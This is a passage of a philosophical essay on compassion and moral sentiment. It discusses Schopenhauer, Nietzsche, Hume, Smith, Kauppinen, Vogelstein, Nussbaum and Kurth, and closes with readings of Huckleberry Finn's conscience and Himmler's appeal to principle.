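Schopenhauer starts from Kant's doctrine that space and time belong to the way people perceive the world, and not to things as they are in themselves. Two identical coins are two because they lie in different places. Without space and time, Schopenhauer argues, there could not be more than one of anything. He concludes that a single being must underlie all appearances and is present in every living thing. On this view, the egoist, who sees a great gulf between himself and everyone else, is under an illusion. A compassionate person sees through it without help from philosophy. Schopenhauer found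 the same idea in the Sanskrit formula *tat tvam asi*, "that art thou".

One problem is that if we can't count things without space and time, we have no more right to say that there is one thing than that there are many. The theory also threatens the proof. If the beggar is really myself, I seem to be looking after myself when I give him money, and Schopenhauer says that such actions have no moral worth. He could reply that an egoist cares only about his own individual person, whereas the giver cares about someone beyond it. But that difference exists whether or not the giver and the beggar are ultimately one.

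Much of Schopenhauer's ethics still holds without his metaphysics. People may still help one another with no thought of themselves, and still need principles for the times when they feel no compassion. Marshall points out that the story of Titus doesn't depend on the metaphysics either. Schopenhauer would mainly lose his explanation of why a compassionate person is right. According to the metaphysics, compassion is a kind of knowledge, and a cruel man is mistaken about what exists. Without that claim, Schopenhauer can still say that Titus is kinder than a man who goes through with the murder, but he needs another account of what the murderer has failed to understand.

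### A motive that nobody can command

The obvious objection to Schopenhauer is that a motive doesn't justify an action. Jealousy moved Othello to kill Desdemona, but it didn't justify the killing. Schopenhauer could reply that he never meant to justify anything, since he denies that ethics tells people what they ought to do. Mannion (2002), in *Mitleid, Metaphysics and Morality*, also considers his ethics mainly descriptive.

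Schopenhauer goes beyond description when he says that some actions have genuine moral worth and others have none. He supports this largely by appealing to what disinterested people admire. Even if he is right about moral worth, an action can have it without being the best thing to do. In Marshall's example, an adult who gives sweets to a toddler in the middle of a tantrum may act from compassion and still make a mistake.

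Kant's point that nobody can feel something on command does little to weaken Schopenhauer's case, because Schopenhauer doesn't command anyone to feel compassion. He thinks that people are born with egoism, malice and compassion in fixed proportions, and that argument can't rid them of malice. Education can teach a kind person about the distant effects of her actions, or persuade a thief that honest work pays better, but it can't change what either of them ultimately wants. If Schopenhauer is right, nothing a moral philosopher says could make a cruel man care about his victims.

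Schopenhauer gives little evidence that moral instruction can't improve people. He argues that if it did, the old would be better than the young, and he thinks they are not. But life might make people worse in some ways while instruction makes them better in others. He also advises anyone planning revenge to picture the victim already in pain and think, "This is my work!" If this helps, people have some control over whether they feel compassion, even if their basic character stays the same. The advice is similar to Kant's recommendation to visit sickrooms.

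### Nietzsche's objections

Friedrich Nietzsche admired Schopenhauer at first, but came to think that his morality of compassion was dangerous. *Nietzsche's Compassion* (Özen, 2021) discusses several of his complaints, including that much of what passes for compassion is partly self-regard, because people get more out of helping than they admit. In Nietzsche's view, they like being able to help, look forward to praise and gratitude, enjoy seeing their efforts succeed, and find it invigorating to end an injustice that has made them angry.

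However, people may enjoy helping without doing it for the enjoyment. A woman who pulls a child out of a pond is delighted when he starts to breathe, but only because she wanted him to live. Schopenhauer himself says that good actions leave people satisfied with themselves. Hoping for gratitude, by contrast, is a selfish motive, and he agrees that it reduces an action's moral worth. Nietzsche may be right about many helpers, but the pleasures he lists don't show that nobody acts from compassion.

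Nietzsche also thought that compassion adds to the world's suffering. If a man is in pain and his friend suffers with him, two people are suffering instead of one. In *The Dawn of Day* (1881), he grants that pity sometimes leads to relief, but he considers the relief insignificant. He says humanity would perish if pity ruled for even a day. In *The Antichrist*, he adds that pity makes suffering contagious and drains people's strength.

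Whether Nietzsche is right that compassion increases suffering depends on how much relief it brings, which he gives no way to measure. If a nurse is slightly upset by a patient's pain and then relieves most of it, there is less suffering overall. The objection is stronger when nobody can help, as when a family watches someone die in pain. It is also stronger against Schopenhauer's view of compassion as shared suffering than against a view of compassion as concern. Nietzsche adds that compassion can paralyse people at the decisive moment. That may be true of a surgeon who can't bear to make a cut, but she might only need to control her compassion.

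Özen reports Cartwright's reply that Nietzsche was attacking pity, while Schopenhauer was praising compassion, a different emotion. Özen disagrees, because Nietzsche's strongest objections are to suffering with other people, which is just what Schopenhauer recommended. Nietzsche's complaint about doubled suffering supports Özen, since it has nothing to do with looking down on anyone.

Schopenhauer and Nietzsche also disagreed about what people should do with their lives. In a letter of 1883, Nietzsche wrote that anyone who wants to act creatively must keep compassion firmly in check. He thought that people who live for others can lose sight of their own aims. *Beyond compassion* (Ansell-Pearson, 2011) describes Nietzsche's alternative in *The Dawn of Day* as an ethics of self-cultivation. A composer who spent every evening comforting unhappy neighbours might never finish her symphony, and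 Nietzsche would count this as a serious loss. Schopenhauer could agree that the symphony would have been valuable, but he would see no moral worth in her writing it if she did so for her own sake.

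## Hume and Smith on feeling corrected by an impartial view

Schopenhauer thought that people can do little about how compassionate they are. David Hume and Adam Smith, two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, also based morality on feeling, but thought that people learn to correct their feelings when they make moral judgements. Both men used "sympathy" to mean something close to empathy.

### The motivation argument

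The best-known argument against moral rationalism comes from Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral judgements move people to act, and stop them from acting.
2. Reason alone can't do either.
3. So moral judgements don't come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People hold back from some actions because they think them unjust, and do others because they feel obliged to. Nobody would bother to teach moral rules if the rules had no effect on what people did.

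In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume defends the second premise by looking at what reasoning does. Some reasoning is abstract, like arithmetic, and the rest discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total alone wouldn't move him. A father who learns that a syrup will stop his daughter's cough buys it because he already wants her to get better. If he cared about neither the syrup nor the cough, knowing that one stops the other wouldn't move him to act. The impulse to act comes from feeling, and reason only directs it, which is why Hume calls reason the "slave of the passions".

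On this view a feeling can go wrong only by resting on a false belief or by leading someone to choose means that won't work, and in both cases Hume thinks the real fault lies in the belief. The couple whose laboratory swapped the samples made the first kind of mistake, and their fear for a child would stop once somebody told them about the swap. But if another couple knew about a real risk and didn't care, Hume would not call them unreasonable. He says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He doesn't mean that such a preference is acceptable, since he thinks an action can deserve blame without being unreasonable.

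Kant and his followers deny the second premise. Kant's philanthropist, numb with grief, sees that he has a duty to help, and Kant thinks this is enough to move him. Hume says this is the only way to escape the argument, but a rationalist can also question the first premise. A forecast of rain comes from observation and calculation, yet it leads people to take umbrellas because they already want to stay dry. Moral judgements might likewise come from reason and move only people who want to do right. To rule this out, the first premise has to mean that moral judgements move people by themselves, and common experience doesn't show that. A swindler may know he is doing wrong and carry on, though Hume could answer that the swindler feels some pull against it and gives way to a stronger one.

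Hume also has an argument that doesn't rely on motivation. An oak drops an acorn, which grows into a tree that overtops and kills its parent. A man who murders his father stands in the same relation to his victim, but nobody blames the tree, so the wrongness of the murder can't be a relation that reason discovers. Hume expects the reply that the man chose to kill, and answers that the choice is only the cause of the death and adds no new relation. This is hard to accept, because the man knows whom he is killing and what he is taking from him, and a rationalist can say that reason finds the wrongness there.

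### How sympathy works and why it fades

If moral judgements come from feeling, Hume needs to explain why people have feelings about conduct that doesn't affect them. In *Of the love of fame*, he describes how sympathy works. Suppose a man sees his neighbour weeping. He can't observe her grief, so he forms an idea of it by inferring it from her face and voice. Hume thinks an idea of a feeling differs from the feeling only in being less lively, so if the man's idea of her grief becomes lively enough, it turns into actual grief.

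The extra liveliness comes from the man's awareness of himself, which is always vivid and passes some of its vividness to whatever he connects with himself. Every human being resembles him to some extent, and someone who shares his language or character resembles him more. Living nearby or belonging to the same family strengthens the connection further. Sympathy weakens with distance because a stranger in another country has fewer of these connections to him.

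Sympathy can also start from the causes of a feeling. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that if he were present at a terrible operation, he would feel pity and terror before it began, as he watched the assistants heat the irons and lay out the bandages.

Sympathy leads to moral approval because people share pleasures as well as pains. A generous woman makes those around her happier, and an observer who shares their pleasure is pleased with the trait that caused it. According to Hume, to be pleased in this way, with no thought of one's own advantage, is to regard the trait as a virtue. He thinks moral approval concerns character, and that an action matters only as a sign of it. If someone locks the generous woman in a dungeon, people still think her virtuous, because her character is still the kind that helps others.

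### The general point of view

Hume raises an objection to his own view that approval comes from sympathy. People sympathise more with their acquaintances than with strangers, so their approval should also weaken with distance. Yet they think equally well of the same quality in China and in England.

Hume argues that people correct their feelings for their own position, as they do with eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody concludes that it is less beautiful, because everyone knows how it would look close up. In the same way, a man may be fonder of his hard-working servant than of Marcus Brutus, the Roman statesman, without thinking the servant more admirable. He knows that he would admire Brutus more if he had known him personally.

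People make these corrections because they would otherwise find it hard to talk to one another. If everyone judged only from their own position, two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could never agree about anybody's character, and each would have to revise their opinions after moving house or making a new friend. So they adopt what Hume calls "steady and general points of view". They set aside their own interests and sympathise with the "narrow circle", his term for the people who have dealings with the person they are judging.

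Correcting sympathy by taking an impartial view partly answers Kant's complaint that sympathy leads to right actions only by luck. The woman who helps the art thief sympathises only with him, but anyone judging him from the general point of view would also sympathise with the people he is robbing.

Justice needs a larger correction of feeling. A judge may have to take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, even though people would often favour the poor man out of compassion. Hume thinks people approve of such verdicts because they sympathise with everyone who benefits from the whole system of law and property. Schopenhauer later made a similar point about cheating the state treasury.

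Hume admits that people's feelings often don't follow their corrected judgements, and that people sometimes correct only their language. Someone may condemn a murder in ancient Rome as firmly as one in her own street, though only the second keeps her awake. On his account, she means that the Roman murder would upset her just as much if it were as close. He also says that a badly planned house may displease him on its owner's behalf, though he still might not give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

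This admission is a problem for the motivation argument, which starts from the claim that moral judgements move people. The judgement about the Roman murder seems to be a belief about what someone would feel if she were closer to it, and it may not move her at all. Hume replies that the feelings people have from the general point of view are faint, but constant enough to compete with self-interest even in practice. That may be true of many judgements, but if people sometimes correct their words and not their feelings, at least some moral judgements are only indirectly connected with feeling.

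### The little finger and the earthquake

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), also compares moral judgement with eyesight. From his desk, a view of woods and distant mountains seems smaller than the room he is sitting in. He can compare their real sizes only by imagining himself at a point equally far from both. Likewise, to compare his own interests fairly with a stranger's, he has to see both sets of interests as a third person with no particular connection to either of them would.

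Smith calls this third person the impartial spectator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks people first learn to see themselves through others' eyes because they want approval. They soon find they can't please everybody, so they imagine a fair and well-informed judge instead. Smith also differs from Hume on sympathy. He thinks it depends on imagining oneself in another person's situation, not just on catching her feelings from her face and voice.

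Smith imagines how a humane man in Europe would react to news that an earthquake had swallowed up China. The man would say how sorry he was, reflect on how precarious life is, and perhaps wonder about the effects on trade. Then he would go back to his business or amusements as calmly as if nothing had happened. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he never saw them.

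Smith asks whether a man would sacrifice a hundred million lives to save his finger, and says that human nature is horrified at the thought. The man's immediate feelings can't explain his restraint, since losing his finger would upset him far more than their deaths. Benevolence can't explain it either, because Smith thinks it is a "feeble spark", too weak to hold back self-love. He credits the restraint to "reason, principle, conscience", meaning the impartial spectator whom the man carries within him. The man learns from this imagined judge that he is only one person among many, and no better than the rest.

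A few lines later, however, Smith describes the motive as a "stronger love", the love of what is honourable and noble and of the dignity of one's own character. So conscience seems to be partly a feeling, but it isn't compassion for the Chinese. Schopenhauer counted living up to a high opinion of oneself as egoism, so he would have found no moral worth in the man's restraint. Smith could reply that such a man is more dependable than one who relies on compassion, because he holds back even when he feels almost nothing for his victims. It is still odd that he thinks about his own character when a hundred million lives are at stake.

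Smith doesn't think the man ought to lie awake over the earthquake in China. He mocks the "whining and melancholy moralists" who want people to grieve constantly for strangers. He claims, without giving a source, that for every person in misery, twenty are happy or at least getting by. He adds that distress about people we can't help does them no good. This argument was stronger in 1759, when a European could do almost nothing for the earthquake's victims.

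The impartial spectator doesn't simply add up gains and losses. Smith says a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if he would gain much more than the rich man would lose, because everyone would rightly be indignant. By Schopenhauer's formula, the theft would be only a small injustice.

### Kauppinen on regulated empathy

Kauppinen (2013) updates the theory in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*. He imagines a beggar who politely asks a rich man for a coin to buy coffee. The rich man says "Not for you, my friend" and brushes past, and the beggar mutters an insult. Anyone who empathises with the beggar will resent the rich man. But the rich man may later explain that he has worked hard for his money and that charity discourages self-reliance. Someone who takes his perspective may resent the beggar instead.

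An observer who empathises with both the rich man and the beggar has to regulate her feelings. She could settle her own mind by drinking with the rich man and forgetting the beggar, but that would put her at odds with everybody who took the beggar's side. Kauppinen thinks she would do better to consider how the incident looks to each man, and to set aside any loyalties and ideals that other people needn't share. This increases her empathy for people who are distant or different from her and reduces it for her friends. If she still resents the rich man, anyone else who regulated their feelings this way could share her resentment.

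Kauppinen prefers Smith's theory to Hume's because Smith's gives resentment and gratitude a central place. He says that if people judged a man by sharing the pleasures of his narrow circle, they would have to think highly of Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, because his cronies no doubt liked him.

Nobody could do all this before every moral judgement, so Kauppinen divides the process into two stages. People first empathise impartially in simple cases, such as one person cheating another, and come to believe that cheating is wrong. They then apply this belief to new cases without having to empathise with anyone. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had objected that tax evasion has no definite victim and that a famine has too many victims to empathise with. Kauppinen can answer that people judge such cases by principles that they, or the people who taught them, formed in simpler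 cases. Schopenhauer's reservoir of principles works in much the same way.

Kauppinen knows of no research on people who regulate their empathy by an ideal of impartiality. The closest he finds is an experiment in which Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israelis a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians. Participants told to respond coldly, like scientists, reported less anger and more support for conciliatory policies than a control group. But detachment isn't the same as impartiality, and the researchers didn't ask for moral judgements.

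Michael Slote, another sentimentalist, thinks that empathy can guide people without this sort of correction. He holds that an action is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern, and he accepts that such concern is naturally stronger for people close at hand. The obligation not to kill someone face to face is therefore, in his view, stronger than the obligation not to kill from the air. Kauppinen compares a soldier who shoots an Afghan family out of frustration with a drone controller in Miami who kills a family with a missile for the same reason. Anyone who imagines being one of the victims will resent both killers equally, even though the soldier may seem more callous, and Kauppinen thinks it almost absurd to say that the drone controller had a weaker obligation.

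All this might explain people's moral judgements without showing that any of them are correct. Kauppinen answers by asking which judgements people would keep if they knew where those judgements came from. Someone who realises that she condemned a man only because he had quarrelled with her brother will lose confidence in her verdict. If she finds instead that it came from empathy with everyone involved, she will probably keep it. But the test gives this result because she already believes that partiality distorts moral judgement, a belief Slote doesn't share.

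The practical argument for impartiality is also limited, because it rests on people's need to get on with those who can quarrel with them. Animals and future children can't, and distant foreigners seldom get the chance. If people ought to judge impartially about them too, there must be some reason besides avoiding conflict.

In *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2016) concludes that it would be unwise to rely on empathy in each case, but that people may need it to understand the point of moral principles. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, may have sincerely believed that morality required him to obey orders. Kauppinen thinks Eichmann would have been less enthusiastic about obeying if he had put himself in the place of the people his orders harmed.

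### Vogelstein on the feelings one has most reason to have

Kauppinen focuses mainly on how people arrive at moral judgements. Eric Vogelstein's *A New Moral Sentimentalism* (2016) analyses wrongness itself. Sentimentalists usually explain wrongness through feelings that respond to a wrong action, such as anger or guilt. Vogelstein instead uses compassion and respect, which dispose people not to do wrong. Roughly, an action is wrong if someone with the compassion and respect that she has most reason to have would be disposed not to do it.

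Suppose a nurse is tempted to ignore a patient's bell so that she can finish her tea. She feels nothing for him, but he is in pain, which gives her a reason to feel compassion. If she felt as much compassion as she has most reason to feel, she would go to him. Ignoring the bell is therefore wrong, whatever she feels. Other cases depend on respect. Reading a friend's diary may cause no suffering if the friend never finds out, but a person who respected her properly wouldn't do it.

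This approach avoids a possible circularity in theories based on guilt. If feeling guilty involves thinking that one has done wrong, guilt can't explain what wrongness is. Compassion involves only the thought that someone is suffering. Vogelstein can also say that a cruel man has reason to feel compassion even if he never will, a criticism Schopenhauer had given up.

The analysis needs reasons that make compassion fitting, and these seem to be facts about the sufferer, such as the patient's pain. A bribe to feel deeply sorry for a millionaire with a slight cold would make compassion useful but not fitting. A rationalist will ask why the pain can't count directly against ignoring the bell, without any mention of compassion. The analysis also wouldn't much help the couple who carry the recessive gene, because they would first have to know how much compassion they have most reason to feel for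 a child who doesn't exist.

### Whether reason does the correcting

None of the four philosophers accepts people's feelings as they are, and a rationalist can say that this concedes the argument. Hume's man who ranks Brutus above his own servant is overruling his affections. Smith's man who would not sacrifice China has grasped that he is one person among many, and Smith himself calls this reason. Kauppinen thinks feelings are a good guide only after people have made them impartial, and Vogelstein thinks the feelings that matter are those people have most reason to have. If reason decides which feelings count, then reason seems to have the authority. Piper's definition of compassion raised the same suspicion because it included a moral principle.

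Hume thinks that reason in the strict sense only discovers what is true. When people say that reason requires them to be impartial, he thinks they are describing a calm passion, which he says in a later work takes a "comprehensive and a distant" view. He gives benevolence and kindness to children as examples of passions that are often calm, and says that people mistake them for reasoning because they cause so little disturbance.

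Imagine a woman who has to choose between two appeals, one for a flood in her own county and one for a famine abroad. She realises that the famine threatens many more people, and that the flood seems more urgent mainly because she knows the streets on the news, so she gives to the famine appeal. Reasoning has redirected her concern, but the numbers would have made no difference to her if she hadn't cared whether people starved.

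A con man writing a fraudulent famine appeal might go through the same reasoning. He may be very good at predicting how an impartial spectator would respond to the appeal, and he can adopt the general point of view as an exercise without being moved. A Kantian will say that the con man isn't responding to the famine as reason requires, but he needn't be mistaken about any of the facts.

The con man shows that taking an impartial view doesn't guarantee concern. But in the woman's case, reasoning may have done more than Hume allows. If she had followed her sympathy alone, she would have sent the money to the flood. Hume could say that she was moved instead by a general benevolence, or by the habit of judging by a standard that other people can share. But she would probably say that a stranger's hunger is as bad as a neighbour's, and that sounds like something she has recognised, not just something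 she wants. If it is, reason can affect what people care about as well as how they pursue it.

Hume's calm passions also make his second premise hard to test. When Kant's philanthropist helps people without feeling anything, Kant says the thought of duty moved him, and Hume would say a passion too calm to notice did. Hume admits that people know such passions more from their effects than from how they feel, so the philanthropist couldn't tell who was right by examining his own mind.

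Even if Hume is right about what moves people, we would need a further argument, such as the one Bernard Williams later gave, to show that the famine gives the woman a reason to help only because she cares about it.

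## Compassion as a judgement or perception of value

Hume and Kant disagreed about what moves people to act, but both set feeling apart from reasoning. Several present-day philosophers think this separation is a mistake. In their view, a woman who feels compassion for people in a famine is thereby aware that what is happening to them is bad. If these philosophers are right, compassion can itself be mistaken, whereas Hume thought only the belief behind it could be.

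Nussbaum points out that people who call compassion irrational could mean either that it involves no thought, like hunger, or that it involves bad thought, like the belief that the earth is flat. In a 1987 death penalty case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a sentence should be a "reasoned moral response" and not "mere sympathy or emotion". But a juror who feels sorry for a defendant because his father beat him has a thought about the defendant's childhood. If that thought is false or beside the point, another juror can tell her so, whereas nobody could argue her out of being hungry.

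### Nussbaum's three judgements

In *Compassion: Tragic Predicaments*, Nussbaum builds her account from Aristotle and from Sophocles' play about the soldier Philoctetes. He accidentally steps on sacred ground, and a snake bites his foot. The wound stinks and his cries spoil the army's religious rites, so his comrades leave him alone on an island for ten years. Nussbaum thinks that when the chorus feels compassion for him, it judges that his suffering is serious, that he didn't bring it on himself, and that he matters to them. She calls the last of these the eudaimonistic judgement, after the Greek word for flourishing. It places the sufferer among the observer's important goals. This isn't selfish, because the observer's goals may include another person's good for that person's own sake.

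Nussbaum drops Aristotle's requirement that the trouble could also happen to the observer. She treats awareness of this shared vulnerability as an aid to compassion, not a part of it. A god who could never be hurt might still care about mortals. But human beings usually need to be reminded that they could suffer too, and Rousseau thought that kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to share their lot.

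Nussbaum also claims that compassion consists only of these judgements, though most people would add that it involves pain. She replies that one person gets a lump in the throat, another a knot in the stomach, and a third notices neither, so no particular sensation can be essential. If "pain" instead means distress at the thought of what happened to Philoctetes, she doubts that we can separate the distress from the thought.

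For Nussbaum, a judgement doesn't have to be put into words. In her 2008 lecture *Compassion: Human and Animal*, she describes how a group of elephants responded after a poacher shot a young female. They worked their tusks under her to lift her up, and one tried to put grass in her mouth. Nussbaum thinks they recognised that something serious had happened to a companion who mattered to them.

### How compassion can be mistaken

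Someone who felt compassion for the dictator whose lackeys didn't grovel enough would be mistaking a trivial misfortune for a serious one. People can also fail to recognize a serious misfortune, even their own. Nussbaum imagines a village woman in India who is badly undernourished and has had almost no schooling, but thinks her life is going well because she has never known anything else. Development workers feel compassion for her, and Nussbaum thinks they are right. A Stoic such as Seneca would have refused to feel compassion for her, because he didn't think hunger or a lack of schooling was very important.

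People also make mistakes about fault. Nussbaum cites the sociologist Candace Clark, who found that Americans are less ready than Europeans to regard poverty as bad luck. Another sociologist, Michele Landis, argues that Franklin Roosevelt won sympathy for the unemployed in the 1930s by getting Americans to think of economic disaster as being like a flood. The way a president talks about unemployment doesn't change whether a man lost his job through laziness, so some of these people must have been wrong about who was at fault. Nussbaum adds that blaming the poor is convenient because it spares people from having to help them.

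It is harder to see how the eudaimonistic judgement could be false. If the judgement is only about what a person's goals happen to be, a king who cares nothing for his subjects makes no mistake in leaving them out, because they aren't among his goals. He is mistaken only if the judgement is about whose good is worth promoting. Nussbaum's wording allows this reading, but calling compassion a judgement doesn't settle whether anyone's good is worth promoting independently of what people care about, which a follower of Hume would deny.

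### Whether the suffering must be undeserved

Critics have mostly attacked the judgement about fault. Kurth (2019), in *Compassion without Cognitivism*, describes a nurse who treats a mass shooter wounded by police. She believes he deserves his wounds but feels compassion for him anyway. Kurth bases the case on Ari Mahler, the Jewish nurse who treated the Pittsburgh synagogue attacker. Kurth also reports Laura Ekstrom's example of a smoker who knew the risks, kept smoking and now has cancer.

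Nussbaum's original account allows for such cases, because she thinks that when we feel compassion for someone at fault, we feel it for the part of the trouble that isn't his fault. A mother may feel compassion for a teenager arrested for drunk driving, because poor judgement is part of being sixteen and nobody chooses to be sixteen. She wouldn't feel it in the same way for a teenager who had tortured a dog to death. The nurse might likewise be thinking of whatever turned the shooter into a killer, but she might equally be thinking only that he is in pain.

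In the 2008 lecture, Nussbaum concedes that adults can feel compassion without asking about fault, as small children do. She discusses Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*, in which a young woman's parents disown her over a brief affair. When she dies, they can't grieve for her properly because they can't stop thinking about what she did. Her dog Rollo, who feels compassion without considering fault, lies on her grave and refuses to eat. Nussbaum still thinks the question of fault matters, since a dog that never blames its owner will stay loyal to a cruel one.

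Given this concession, compassion for a guilty man's pain need not be mistaken. His guilt seems to bear more on what others should do about the pain. The nurse can dress the shooter's wounds and also want him to go to prison. The question of desert doesn't affect the case of the couple who carry the recessive gene, because no child could deserve an inherited illness.

### Seeing that something is bad

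Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet defend a perceptual theory of emotion, on which feeling an emotion is more like seeing than like judging. A ripe tomato looks red to someone before she forms any opinion about it. In the same way, a person who feels compassion experiences someone's plight as bad. Tappolet thinks a person can have this experience without the concepts needed to describe it, which makes it easier to understand how small children feel compassion. Unless the person has grounds for doubt, the experience also gives her some justification for believing that the plight is bad, as the look of the tomato justifies believing that it is red.

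In *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, Kauppinen uses an optical illusion to develop a similar view of moral intuitions. Two squares on a chequered board are exactly the same shade of grey, but one looks lighter, even after you have checked that they match. So how the squares look to you differs from what you believe about them. You aren't being irrational when this happens, as you would be if you believed both that the shades were the same and that they were different.

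Emotions often persist in this way. A father might hold his daughter's arm while a doctor stitches a cut in her numbed hand. She says she can't feel anything, and he believes her, but he still feels a pang of compassion every time the needle goes in. If compassion is a judgement that someone is suffering, he both believes and doesn't believe that his daughter is in pain. On the perceptual theory, he has one belief and an experience that conflicts with it, like someone looking at the squares.

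Nussbaum could reply that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, especially when they haven't fully taken something in. That may be true of a widow who still lays the table for two. It doesn't fit the father so well, because he acts on his belief that the anaesthetic has worked. If he believed his daughter was in pain, he would ask the doctor to stop.

The comparison with illusions may understate how irrational an emotion is when it persists against someone's judgement. Nobody tries to overcome the illusion of the squares, but people who are terrified of flying often think their fear unreasonable and pay a therapist to help them lose it. Such an emotion seems more irrational than an optical illusion but less irrational than a plain contradiction. The perceptual theory explains the father's case better than Nussbaum's theory does, but it has trouble explaining why the frightened passenger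 should criticise himself for his fear.

Emotions also differ from ordinary perceptions, such as seeing the squares, because emotions move people to act. Kauppinen is fairly convinced that giving money to street beggars does them no good. Yet when he sees a beggar's weather-worn face and hears a polite request, it sometimes seems to him that he really ought to give, and he feels a pull to do it.

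### Kurth's two levels

Kurth argues that Nussbaum's judgements are neither all necessary for compassion nor sufficient for it. He imagines hearing that a tornado has struck towns in Kansas, where his family has roots. He judges that the suffering is serious and undeserved, and that it bears on his own life, but he feels anger instead of compassion. Nussbaum would say that he doesn't really care about the victims, so he hasn't made the eudaimonistic judgement. Kurth answers that this reply concedes his point, because caring is a feeling and a motive, and her theory was supposed to need only judgements.

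In Kurth's own account, compassion has two levels. At the lower level, a person responds to someone's distress as bad and feels moved to help, without applying any concepts. Kurth labels the content of this response "another-suffering-bad". At the higher level, the person thinks of the sufferer as enduring a serious misfortune that merits attention, and can reason about whether that is true. He holds that the lower level is the foundation and that our idea of who merits compassion develops from it.

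Part of Kurth's evidence comes from infants. By nine months, some show signs of sadness when an unfamiliar person is distressed, and those who do are more likely to help others later in childhood. Kurth also argues that Nussbaum and her critics could agree about everything the nurse believed and still disagree about whether she should have felt compassion for the shooter. They must then share an idea of compassion that doesn't depend on a list of beliefs, which Kurth thinks is an idea of the feeling and the urge to help.

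Kurth thinks the lower level can change. Practice and thinking about who merits compassion can both gradually alter when people feel it. He cites research that compared compassion training with a technique in which people watching someone in distress imagine that the story ends better than it seems to. The technique reduced their bad feelings, while the training increased their good ones. Only the training raised activity in brain areas associated with reward and affiliation. Kurth concludes that the training works through feeling. But the trainees may also have come to think that strangers matter, and activity in those areas can't rule that out.

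The two theories are closer than they look. If elephants can make Nussbaum's judgements, these judgements need no words and perhaps few concepts, and it is hard to say how they differ from Kurth's lower level. The remaining dispute is whether someone could have all the relevant thoughts and not be moved. The tornado example suggests that someone could, unless we decide in advance that anyone who isn't moved can't have had the thoughts.

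### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy from Missouri in the days of slavery. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he believes helping a slave escape is stealing, and Miss Watson has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tells them he is white. Afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

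Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, notices that Huck has several arguments for handing Jim over and none against it, only a feeling. Bennett calls the feeling sympathy, a word he uses for every kind of fellow-feeling, including compassion. He doesn't think such feelings always favour the right action. A mother whose sick child screams and clings to her may feel too sorry for the child to let the doctor examine him.

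Kurth explains Huck's case as a conflict between the two levels of compassion. Huck feels for Jim at the lower level, but at the higher level he thinks that Jim's situation doesn't merit compassion. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gives Huck more credit. On the raft, Huck has had plenty of evidence that Jim is a person like himself. They speak the same way and believe the same superstitions, and Huck has even found himself apologising to Jim. Huck never reasons about any of this, but Arpaly thinks he has absorbed it, and that this is largely why he can't betray Jim. Helping Jim is right because Jim is a person. So, in her view, Huck acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one, and he deserves praise.

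Unlike Kant, Arpaly holds that people deserve moral praise for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they think of it as right. She imagines an extremist called Ron who believes that killing people is generally not wrong, but that killing Jews is. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. In her view, Ron acts from a sense of duty but deserves no credit. Huck would deserve none either if he had merely gone soft, as people do when they see an animal with big eyes.

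James Montmarquet has objected that Huck can't deserve praise because he doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this and defends Huck's sympathetic response. The rest of the novel poses a harder problem for this defence. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) points to the final chapters, in which slave-catchers have locked Jim in a cabin and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a game. The boys fill the cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Even on the raft, when Jim talks of stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck feels for their owner, not the children.

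Clarke concludes that Huck's upbringing shaped his sympathies as well as his principles, so the sympathies are a poor check on the principles. He suggests that on the raft Huck had realised only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves, which would explain the lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's theory does. In a later paper, Arpaly says Huck deserves praise if he did act because of Jim's humanity, whatever Twain intended. That is a fair defence of her theory, but Huck himself couldn't have said what he was responding to, and in real life other people would find it just as hard to tell.

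In the later paper, Arpaly also says that she isn't defending emotion as such. In her example, Ted, who believes that drinking is immoral, buys a drink for a friend in a crisis because he knows it will help her to talk. He does the right thing for the right reason, though he may not feel any strong emotion. Compassion is one way of responding to another person's need, and Arpaly allows for other ways.

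### Himmler's principles

Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and its concentration camps. According to Bennett, Himmler also felt a conflict between his principles and his sympathies, but he acted on his principles. In a speech to SS generals about the murder of the Jews, he praised them for having "remained decent fellows" after seeing hundreds of corpses lying side by side. He told his doctor that the killing would be a great burden for him. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to the conflict.

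Bennett may be too trusting of Himmler. Himmler wanted his officers to go on killing, so he had an obvious motive for telling them that their discomfort was noble, and his stomach trouble might have come from disgust or strain. But even if Himmler felt no compassion, some of his men probably did, and they treated it as a weakness to overcome. On the perceptual theory, they were ignoring evidence, because their compassion was an accurate perception that something terrible was happening to the people in front of them.

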